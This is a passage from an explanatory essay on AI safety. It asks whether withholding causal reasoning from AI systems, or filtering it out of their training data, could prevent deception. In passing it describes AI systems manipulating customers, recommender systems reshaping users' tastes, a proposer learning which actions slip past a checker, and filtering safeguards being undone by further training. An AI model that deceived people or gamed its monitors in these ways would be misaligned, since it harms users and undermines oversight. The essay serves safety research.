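The adaptation theorem's most important assumption for safety is that the agent's decision affects only the reward. Deceiving someone means affecting them, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the behaviour that motivates withholding. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to agents that do affect their environment, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof, but they have not proved this. The goal theorem does apply to agents that influence people, provided those people keep responding in the same way.

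The theorem also assumes that an agent knows exactly what has changed, whereas real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with unannounced changes is harder than coping with announced ones, so it requires at least the same knowledge. The reply is sound, but the theorem applies only to agents that have low regret after every change, and an agent that has to detect changes for itself is less likely to meet that condition.

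A more serious limitation is how competent the agent has to be. The bettor has to bet well even when something prevents every patient from recovering, or when half the cases have their severity reversed. Neither of the DeepMind papers shows that any deployed AI system is this robust. The goal theorem requires less than it seems to, because its proof uses only about n of the possible goals to recover each probability. But these goals are peculiar, like the one with the red and green screens. If a program were good at selling but bad at such puzzles, the theorem would guarantee nothing about it. Richens and colleagues think other, perhaps more ordinary, sets of tasks would also suffice, but they leave finding them to future work.

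The converse of the theorems also doesn't hold, because an agent with an accurate world model may still perform badly if it plans badly. Poor performance therefore doesn't show that an agent lacks such a model.

### Information that an agent may not use

Both theorems show that someone questioning the agent could reconstruct the model from its policy, but not that the agent contains a separate model or uses one to decide what to do. In principle, a vast table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the goal theorem without planning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The conference version of their paper is titled *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain" is closer than "need" to what they prove.

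Even the word "contain" is open to objection, because many people take a world model to be a part of a mind that represents the world for other parts to use. Decision theorists have long known that people whose choices are consistent in certain ways can be described as maximising expected utility, even if they never calculate utilities. The new theorems could likewise describe an agent's behaviour without describing its thinking.

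Richens and colleagues argue that their result is stronger than these older theorems in one respect. The older theorems can assign beliefs, true or false, to almost any consistent agent, even one that acts at random. The goal theorem recovers the environment's actual probabilities, which the agent's choices could not reliably reflect unless the agent had somehow acquired information about them. This answers the suspicion that the model is only the questioner's interpretation of the agent's behavior. The theorem doesn't show how the agent stores or uses the information, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

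A developer who wants to remove the information gains nothing from this distinction, because a questioner can recover the same model as long as the agent makes the same choices. Changing how the agent stores the information, or deleting a component that looks like a world model, would make no difference unless the agent's behaviour also changed. But a developer who only wants to stop the agent from planning with certain information has more options, since neither theorem requires the agent to plan.

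### Counterfactuals are not covered

The model recovered in the adaptation theorem can answer observational and interventional questions. The theorem does not extend to counterfactual questions, because the best decision after a change depends only on how likely each outcome is after that change.

Two earlier models of the clinic, for example, predicted the same result for every experiment but gave different probabilities that an untreated patient would have recovered with treatment. A perfect bettor would place the same bets under both models, whatever the doctors did and however severe the cases were, so the bets could not show which model was true. The goal theorem has the same limit, because transition probabilities give how often an action leads to a result but not what a different action would have done on a particular occasion. Richens and colleagues note that a world model can support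 counterfactual reasoning only with additional assumptions about structure.

These theorems therefore don't rule out that a developer could withhold counterfactual reasoning and still have a robust and versatile agent. But this would do little to prevent deception, because a bluff like the weak defender's requires only interventional knowledge.

### Agents that need to know less

Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent, meaning one whose goals are all about the very next state, can act optimally without encoding any transition probability. They consider an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects. A questioner can therefore learn nothing about any given transition probability from an optimal myopic agent's policy, which is compatible with every value from 0 to 1.

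A myopic agent, such as a sales program that optimizes only for the current customer's decision, has to learn that a compliment works better than a discount, but not that compliments work 70% of the time. It needs the exact figures only if it has to weigh longer plans, such as whether to risk annoying a customer today for the sake of a sale next month. This is less reassuring than the theorem may make it seem. Myopia limits how far ahead the agent plans more than its influence at each step, because knowing which message works best is enough to manipulate the customer.

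The adaptation theorem applies to myopic agents too. The bettor outside the clinic makes one decision and collects the reward at once, but still has to know the causal model to bet well after every change. A myopic agent can do without the probabilities only if it has to cope with a narrower range of changes.

Richens and Everitt expect agents that face fewer kinds of change to need less causal knowledge, but they have not worked out how much less. In the clinic, for example, suppose a bettor can see each patient's severity and treatment. The bettor then needs to know only the four recovery rates, however the doctors decide whom to treat, and not whether severity came before or after treatment. The adaptation theorem excludes this shortcut because the changes it covers include the loss of an observation. If the bettor could no longer see severity, the order of events would matter again. So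 a developer who can guarantee that a system always has the right measurements can let it know less about causes.

Developers could also retrain the system after every change. A program that relearns the recovery rates at each hospital can predict well at all of them, although no single version contains the clinic's causal model. The causal information is spread across the data from all the hospitals. But the program will make bad predictions at each new hospital until enough results have come in, which may be unacceptable if those predictions harm the first patients.

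Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments, as Richens and colleagues show by comparing the two theorems. Suppose a treatment program records each day whether a patient has an infection and whether the patient has a fever. To pursue goals such as curing the infection or lowering the fever, it needs to know how likely each combination is on the day after it gives each drug. It does not need to know that the infection causes the fever rather than the reverse. It would need to know this if the hospital started cooling all its patients with ice, because it would then have to predict whether cooling will cure the infection. In a stable environment, an agent can therefore be ignorant of many causal relations among the things around it, but it still has to know the effects of its own actions, which is the knowledge that deception requires.

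A capable agent can also fail to learn small and rare effects. If a result follows an action 1% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on 101-step goals could misjudge that probability by up to 1.5 percentage points, so it could treat the result as something that never happens.

For a developer, the most useful limit of the adaptation theorem may be that it covers only the causes of the reward. A program that scores points for predicting the shapes of proteins does not need to learn how people respond to flattery, because flattery does not affect its score. If the developer also trains the program on users' ratings, people's tastes and weaknesses do affect the reward, and learning about them would help the program keep its ratings high as those tastes change.

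## Which useful work can be done without it, and what would safety lose?

Much useful work, such as AI hurricane forecasting, needs only prediction under familiar conditions, and a system can do it without working out what any action would cause. But debugging a program or running a long task requires a system to predict the effects of its own steps. Several safety precautions, such as checking a plan for side effects, require this too, so withholding causal reasoning would remove some protections along with some dangers.

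### Sorting tasks by the question they ask

The table gives the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder that can answer each task's central question.

| Task | Central question | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape | Which shape goes with this sequence? | Observational |
| Forecasting a hurricane | Where do storms like this one go next? | Observational |
| Translating a letter | What would a translator write here? | Observational |
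| Reading a scan | Do scans like this come from patients with tumours? | Observational |
| Choosing a treatment | Will this patient do better if we give the drug? | Interventional |
| Debugging code | Will the test pass if I change this line? | Interventional |
| Designing an experiment | What would each theory predict if we heated the sample? | Interventional |
| Running a long task | What will this step do to the later ones? | Interventional |
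| Explaining a failure | Would the bridge have stood with thicker bolts? | Counterfactual |
| Assigning blame | Would the pedestrian have been unhurt if the driver had slowed down? | Counterfactual |
| Learning from a near miss | What if the nurse had not noticed the wrong dose? | Counterfactual |

A system can sometimes answer an interventional question without reasoning about causes, because people have already done that reasoning. If a hospital runs a randomised trial of two drugs, a program that predicts recovery from the drug and the patient's symptoms will give the right answer, since chance decided who got which drug. This works for decisions that recur often enough for someone to test them in advance. A programmer facing a new bug has no such trial, so withholding causal reasoning would make AI less useful mainly for unfamiliar decisions.

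Observational tasks can also become harder when conditions change, as they did for the program that predicted 58% recovery at a hospital that treats everyone. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that purely statistical methods may be enough when a system has to meet one requirement under a limited range of changes. They argue that a system that must be accurate, fair and robust at once has to distinguish stable mechanisms from accidental correlations, and that observational data generally isn't enough to do this.

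Most jobs also mix tasks that need causal reasoning with tasks that don't. A translator of advertisements has to consider how readers will react, and a radiologist who finds a shadow has to decide whether a biopsy would help. A developer could therefore withhold causal reasoning much more easily from a tool that does one part of a job than from an assistant that does all of it.

### A forecaster that never acts

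Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

Google DeepMind trained its weather model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms (*WeatherNext*, 2026). The model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state a little later, then repeats this from its own prediction to forecast up to 15 days ahead. It produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm, which forecasters can turn into maps of the chance of dangerous winds. On average, its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

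Researchers outside the company have found a similar advantage. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN, the Google DeepMind design behind these forecasts, with the main European physics-based system. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went.

The model does not choose interventions. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center decide what to publish, and officials decide whom to evacuate. A storm does not respond to its forecast, so the model cannot improve its accuracy by influencing what it predicts. It therefore lacks the kind of incentive that leads a recommender system to change its users' tastes.

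The skill of AI weather models also doesn't seem to depend on following causes to their effects. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one network to predict the next day's weather and an identical one to predict the previous day's. The first gave useful predictions up to 9.1 days ahead, and the second up to 6.5 days back. A physics simulation can't run backwards like this, because tiny errors quickly become huge.

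The researchers say the model is accurate and can run backwards because its training data leave out small, fast processes. Another AI forecaster, Pangu-Weather, has versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. Small disturbances spread more realistically in the one-hour version, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version, which was less faithful to the physics. This is not a clean test, because shorter steps also give errors more chances to build up.

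### Where the forecaster would fail

Some forecasting weaknesses have little to do with causal reasoning. Chalumeau and colleagues found that *WeatherNext*'s underlying design places the strongest winds well in its weather maps but still understates their speed. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. Specialists therefore compare and blend several models, and use live aircraft and satellite data to judge the storm's structure.

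The lack of causal knowledge matters when someone asks what would happen if conditions were different. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies climate emulators, networks that imitate slow climate simulations or learn from historical weather. In the historical record, carbon dioxide and sea temperatures rose together, so an emulator can predict warming accurately while attributing it to the wrong one of the two.

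The researchers exposed this by running the emulator over the historical period with carbon dioxide held at its 1940 level but with sea temperatures and sea ice as they really were. Most of the surface warming should have remained, since the seas were still warm, but the emulator's predictions became cooler over much of the globe. No test on ordinary historical data would have revealed the fault, because carbon dioxide and sea temperatures always move together in that data.

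They then repaired it by adding one piece of physics, a known formula for carbon dioxide's direct effect on the atmosphere. They held constant the carbon dioxide level that the network receives and briefly retrained the network on the data it already had. When they tested the method on a related emulator, in simulations where carbon dioxide varied independently of sea temperature, the error fell by 32%. Accuracy under ordinary conditions stayed about the same. People can therefore give a narrow predictor one causal link without giving it a general ability to reason about causes, but they need to know that link almost exactly.

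A hurricane model would be even less useful to a governor who wants to know whether an evacuation will save lives, because its training data cover storms, not evacuations. Adding records of past evacuations might make matters worse, because officials evacuate the places in most danger. A program could learn that evacuated counties have more deaths and recommend that people stay home.

After a disaster, scientists ask counterfactual questions about how much some cause contributed to it. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) answers a question of this kind using an emulator with an explicit causal graph. It strengthens the El Niño during an unusually warm spell in a simulated climate and finds that temperatures would have been even higher. Most emulators give users no explicit way to make such changes, according to *Earth System World Model for What-If Simulations* (2026).

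But a model that only predicts can still help a person plan. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that lets a computer calculate how each small change in the starting conditions would affect the outcome. They found small changes that would have sent Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into the US East Coast, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Nobody can make such changes to the atmosphere at will, but the search was meant to help people prepare for rare disasters.

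The same kind of search would be dangerous with a program that predicts how a person will reply to a message. Someone could use the program to find the message most likely to get the reply they want, even though the program only predicts replies. The hurricane model is safe partly because it only makes predictions, and partly because those predictions are about storms rather than people.

### Do abilities rise and fall together?

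A general assistant trained without causal reasoning might also get worse at tasks that don't obviously need it. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, possibly because all their abilities depend on something shared. If so, a developer couldn't weaken causal reasoning without weakening the other abilities too.

In 1904, Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and he proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain this. Researchers now look for such a factor in AI models, often by computing the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models.

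Zhu (2026) gives the newest figures in *One Capability or Many?*, which analyses a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation across 96 model configurations (some of them the same model at different effort settings) and 12 tests. Earlier studies also found that one factor accounted for most of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, using 156 models and 10 tests, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% with 19 models and five tests.

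The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that 17 tests produce. Rankings from tests of different kinds of ability correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as rankings from tests of the same kind (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest share of variation explained by a first component, about half. The studies use different tests and methods, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but all find one dominant dimension.

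None of this shows that one ability can't be removed from a single model, because the correlation was observed across many models and doesn't tell us what happens when one of them is changed. Households with more cars also tend to have more televisions, because richer households buy more of both, but selling a car doesn't affect the television. Newer models likewise tend to have more computing power, better data and better training methods, which could raise every score even if the abilities were separate inside the network.

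Release date accounts for part of the pattern. When Krakauer removed the upward trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the dominant factor also tracked release date closely. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share, measured slightly differently, from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true drop could be zero. The pattern that remains after adjusting for date may still have a common cause, such as one company training its models better than another did in the same month.

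Psychologists disagree about the general factor in human intelligence for the same reason. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical summary of test scores from a single mechanism that causes them, and a large first component establishes only the summary.

There are also signs of separate abilities beneath the general one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models that found three related factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu could predict a model's score on a missing test slightly better from several factors than from one overall average, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between coding and science scores across 34 models, but individual developers departed from the trend. Over four releases, DeepSeek's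 models moved about 16 points from relative strength in science towards relative strength in coding. The developers themselves reported most of those scores.

Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities. After removing the first component from five tests, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25 whether or not the abilities compete.

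A more basic problem is that every developer of the models in these studies was trying to make them good at nearly everything, and none tried to withhold causal reasoning. Neither Zhu's nor Krakauer's set of tests includes one devoted to causal reasoning. The results could come from a shared mechanism or from separate abilities that improve together. To find out which, someone has to remove causal reasoning from a model and measure what else changes.

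### Two treatments that save the same number of patients

Richens, Beard and Thompson argue in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that a system cannot reliably avoid harming people without counterfactual reasoning. Their argument challenges the assumption that a system is safer with less causal and counterfactual reasoning, on which the case for withholding it depends.

They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without it.

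The definition of harm compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U measures how well off the person is, the harm is the expected value of

max(0, U under the default action − U as things turned out)

given what is known about the case. If the person would have been no better off under the default, the harm is zero. Benefit is the same comparison in reverse. On average, benefit minus harm equals the improvement over the default. The first treatment has a benefit of 30 points and no harm, and the second has a benefit of 40 points and a harm of 10. A program that compares only survival rates finds a 30-point improvement in both cases and can't tell them apart.

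Changing the program's reward, for example by penalising deaths under the second treatment more heavily, would make it choose the first, but this fix would fail if a change in the disease or the drugs reversed the two treatments' effects. The first would then cure 80% of patients and kill 20%, while the second would cure 60% and have no effect on the rest. Both survival rates would still be 80%, so retraining on new results wouldn't change the program's choice. It would keep choosing the first treatment, which would now kill people who would otherwise have lived.

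Richens and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call an objective factual if it scores an action using only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. For any factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes will make the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, even if the system retrains after the change. Needlessly harmful means that another action would do less harm and be at least as good for the person on average. The proof assumes that there are at least two possible actions besides the default, and that the person cares enough about outcomes that no action is best regardless of its result. Recording whether patients died of the disease or the drug would help in the example, but some other change would make the best policy under the improved objective needlessly harmful too.

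General caution cannot replace counterfactual reasoning about harm. In another example, Alice has $80 in a very uncertain investment with an expected return of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. Although the trade cannot hurt her, an assistant that penalises uncertainty never chooses it, however cautious it is, because the trade leaves the uncertainty unchanged. If it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers Alice's expected return, because it distinguishes losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

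The researchers also applied the definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. When they heavily penalised harm, measured against taking no drug, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, small gains in effect come with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%.

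These are calculations from a model, not results from patients who took the lower dose. Like the counterfactual answers for the clinic, they depend on an assumption that trials cannot test directly, in this case about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

The theorem proves only that a harmful change exists, not that such changes are common or that the harm would be large. In the example of the two treatments, the same number of patients die either way, so someone who cares only about how many survive has no reason to object to the second treatment. The result matters to those who think that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, as medical ethics traditionally holds. Richens and colleagues mention a rival definition of harm, but it also depends on what other actions would have led to, so adopting it would not remove the need for counterfactuals.

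The ability to reason counterfactually does not solve the problem by itself either. The proof concerns what a system optimises, so it also covers a system that reasons very well about counterfactuals but is rewarded only for outcomes. A system that tried to avoid harm would still need the right causal model. Even a perfect reasoner would be fooled after the two treatments changed places if it knew only the survival rates. Withholding counterfactual reasoning therefore does not create this danger, which most current systems already face, but it rules out a remedy.

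### Precautions that use the same reasoning

Other precautions require only interventional predictions. Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance money, did not intend the fire to destroy Alice's car. An AI system that could not predict how fire spreads would not intend that either, but if it set the same fire, the car would still burn. Withholding causal reasoning can prevent a system from doing harm as a means to its goal, but make it more likely to do harm by accident.

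Checking a plan before acting means predicting what each step will do, which matters most when a mistake is permanent, like a bad push in Sokoban. A coding agent about to delete a folder, for example, needs to know which programs will stop working. If it deletes the folder to find out, it may not be able to recover the files.

Learning from near misses requires counterfactual reasoning. If a nurse notices a wrong dose just in time, the patient is fine, and a system that learns only from outcomes will record a success. To learn that the procedure is dangerous, the system has to work out what would have happened if the nurse had missed the error.

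Honest explanation depends on causal reasoning. Binkyte and colleagues point out that people naturally explain things in terms of interventions and counterfactuals. When a bank's program rejects a loan, the applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. The bank can find out by changing the income on the form and running the program again, so the program does not have to work this out itself. Rerunning the program is also more reliable than asking it, since a model's own account of its reasoning can be wrong, as Claude's was when it explained how it did addition. But the rerun does not show whether earning more would make the applicant more likely to repay.

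An honest speaker also has to avoid misleading people with true statements, which requires predicting what the listener will conclude. A doctor who says a drug "halves the risk" may need to add that the risk was already tiny. The doctor knows to add this by predicting how the patient would otherwise misunderstand, and a deceiver could use the same prediction to mislead the patient.

These precautions don't all depend on the same knowledge, so the choice of what to withhold matters. If a developer withheld only reasoning about how people respond, the system could still foresee a fire or a broken program, but it would be worse at explaining things and at noticing when it had misled someone. Withholding only counterfactual reasoning seems like a bad choice, because it would make near misses and harm harder to recognise and still leave most deception possible.

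### Could a checker or a person do it instead?

A developer might try to keep these precautions by giving causal reasoning to a separate system. An AI without causal reasoning would propose actions, and the separate system would predict their effects and veto the dangerous ones. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own, could fill the second role.

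The arrangement has an advantage, because the system that can foresee how people will react does not choose what to say to them. But the approved actions are safer when fewer of the proposals are dangerous. Suppose that only one in ten of the first system's proposals is safe, and that the checker approves every safe proposal and 1% of the dangerous ones. About eight in every 100 approved actions would then be dangerous. If 99% of the proposals were safe, the same checker would let through about one dangerous action in 10,000. Taking foresight away from the planning system could therefore reduce safety more than the checker improves it.

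The checker's role can also grow from vetoing dangerous actions, which gives it limited influence over what happens, to picking the proposal most likely to succeed. It is then choosing actions by their predicted effects, and the two systems together amount to the kind of planner the developer wanted to avoid. The theorems on competence apply to the pair, so if together they can handle a wide enough range of goals, it must be possible to infer how the environment works from their joint choices. And if the developer trains the first system on the checker's verdicts, it may learn by trial and error which proposals get through, including ones the checker wrongly approves.

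The reasoning could instead stay with people, as it does at the National Hurricane Center. In eNCA's report, Brown says the hurricane specialist "becomes more important than ever". But forecasting suits this arrangement unusually well, because there are only a few storms at a time, people have days to decide, and everyone soon finds out whether the forecast was right. A coding agent may take thousands of steps in an afternoon, and a person who had to predict the effects of each one would do much of the work the agent was meant to save.

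How people's judgement enters the system also matters. Richens and colleagues describe a health assistant whose reward includes feedback from Alice and her doctors, who penalise it for harmful treatments. If that feedback becomes a fixed score for actions and outcomes, the theorem still applies, and some change in circumstances will make the assistant choose needlessly harmful treatments. Doctors who review each new treatment can take the change into account if they notice it.

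## Can it be kept out by choosing the training data?

Developers can keep a model largely ignorant of a well-defined subject by leaving it out of the training data, and the ignorance sometimes survives a good deal of further training. Causal reasoning would be much harder to leave out, because nearly every kind of text contains it. Some writers have proposed leaving out only what teaches a model about people, which would remove less data but still a very large amount.

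### Models that never read about dangerous viruses

To filter training data, a developer collects examples of what the model should not learn, builds a program that recognises similar material, and deletes whatever it flags before training. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists filtering as one of five safeguards in current use, but companies publish few details of what they delete.

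The strongest public evidence that filtering works comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. Their filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from thousands of scientific papers. This flagged about 8% of documents. A second program, trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, then selected which of these to delete. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

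The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models were trained on unfiltered data, some on data filtered through both stages, and some on data from which a stricter filter had deleted everything the blocklist flagged. The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, in the usual format and in a harder one where the model could not compare the options. Guessing would score about 25%.

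| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options not shown together | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then second program | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version, and their general scores barely changed. Their higher scores on the usual version may come partly from clues in the answer options. The models were small, and even the unfiltered one had not learned much hazardous biology, so the filter did not have much to keep out.

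The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on papers about hazardous biology. The models remained resistant after 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not very many. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good data, since the public collection of tests and papers they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

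### Later results

Filtering can also work on parts of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medicine out of a model while leaving biology in. They were partly inspired by GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from scraps of it in English documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such scraps or delete the English around them. Their filter hid individual medical words and phrases.

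Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal on biology, but no worse on more distant subjects. Deleting whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. The effect of filtering grew with model size, although Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

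Filtering is sometimes easier to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but stayed about as good on other proteins. Further training on the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

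### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

A filtered model can also get the missing facts without further training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but easy with the summary of a particular scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models did well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that online search tools can supply missing material in the same way. O'Brien has since warned companies not to treat filtering as a robust solution, because it "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

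The filter removed facts about biology, but the models could still use facts that someone gave them. This is a gap in the defence for biology. It also suggests that filtering may be the wrong kind of tool for withholding causal reasoning, because the developer wants to remove an ability to use facts, not the facts themselves.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Other researchers have had less success filtering out toxic language. Their filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones, perhaps because toxicity requires no precise knowledge. Causal reasoning is a skill rather than a fact or a tendency, so neither result shows whether a filter could remove it. The answer depends largely on whether models learn it from a few documents or from many.

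### Tracing a model's reasoning to its training data

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied which training documents affect a model's answers. Two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as the slope of a line through two points. The study estimated how each of 5 million documents from the models' training data had changed the probability of each answer. It used a mathematical approximation because testing this directly would have meant retraining the model without each document in turn.

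For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to a factual question 55% of the time and the answer to a reasoning question 7% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The documents that influenced reasoning often demonstrated a method instead of giving the answer. For the slope questions, they included a short program that calculates the slope of any line, and a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. Code was especially influential. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance.

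The study covers only simple mathematics and a small sample of the training data, so it does not show where causal reasoning comes from. But if models learn causal reasoning in a similar way, deleting the answers to causal questions would do little to remove it. A model that had read how to weight two groups by their size could apply the method to the clinic, even if it had never read about a clinic.

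Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by influence instead of by subject, which would mean finding the most influential documents and deleting them. One of Ruis and colleagues' results is somewhat encouraging. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the influence on reasoning than on factual answers, although this may be noise. When the team removed influential documents from a smaller set of training data and retrained a model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. But ranking an entire training set for one question takes about as much computing as training the model. The top documents, such as a page that teaches weighted averages, would also be useful for more than causal reasoning.

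A model may get some of what it needs for reasoning from data other than meaningful text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary data. This improved their later learning from language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of sequence improve particular reasoning skills. Neither study tested causal reasoning, but both suggest that a filter for causal content could miss some of the data that helps a model reason.

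### What a filter for causes would have to delete

Textbooks and papers about causal inference would be the easiest material to remove. There are relatively few of them and they have a distinctive vocabulary, so a filter like the one for biology could probably catch most of them. But a model could still learn causal reasoning from everyday examples, as most people do without ever reading a textbook on the subject.

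A filter could also delete sentences about what would have happened, many of which are easy to find by searching for phrases such as "would have". This might weaken counterfactual reasoning but would again leave most deception possible.

To withhold interventional reasoning as well, the filter would have to remove material from almost every kind of text.

| Kind of text | Example of what it teaches about causes | What else the model would lose |
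|---|---|---|
| Code | A programmer changes one line and the error disappears | Programming |
| Recipes | Dough tears if the cook does not let it rest | Cooking and much everyday physics |
| Manuals | If the pump hums but does not turn, clear the blade | Repair and technical support |
| History | A bad harvest raised the price of bread, and riots followed | Most explanations of past events |
| Fiction | A character lies to protect a friend and loses another friend's trust | Dialogue and much common sense |
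| Science | Fertilised plants grew taller than plants in the same soil without fertiliser | Most experimental results |

Hiding individual phrases, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, would keep more of each document. But many causal claims contain no word like "because". "She broke the vase" describes a cause and its effect, as do most sentences with verbs such as "melt", "wake" or "persuade". Even a recipe that explains nothing lists its steps in an order that works. The filter would also mislabel some text, and in Rathi and Radford's experiments, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more, but the stricter filters in those experiments made models worse at everything.

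Causal reasoning would also be easier to restore than hazardous biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a shortage of good data would slow down anyone trying to restore hazardous knowledge, but examples of causal reasoning are plentiful. Any software company has thousands of records of what a programmer changed and what happened next, and a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning produces more every time it runs a test.

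Replacing the deleted material with false claims is unlikely to help either. When O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately incorrect biology to the training data, their filtered models' scores on hazardous biology often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

None of these studies tried to filter out causal reasoning, so the case against filtering it out has not been tested by experiment. A partial filter might weaken the ability enough to be useful. But Anthropic has warned that even some narrower abilities, with both good and dangerous uses, may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

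Choosing the data is more practical when the developer starts with a small dataset than when they try to remove material from a large one. For example, Google DeepMind's hurricane model was trained on weather records, so there were no novels or advice columns to remove.

### Leaving out people

A developer could let a model reason about engines and molecules and withhold only what it needs for reasoning about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for building advanced AI without "human models", meaning models of what people prefer or approve of and of how they think and behave.

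One of their main arguments is that such models make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose experts inspect an AI's design for a new city's transit system. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about the experts, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. But if it also knows what experts approve of, it may have chosen the plan to win their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

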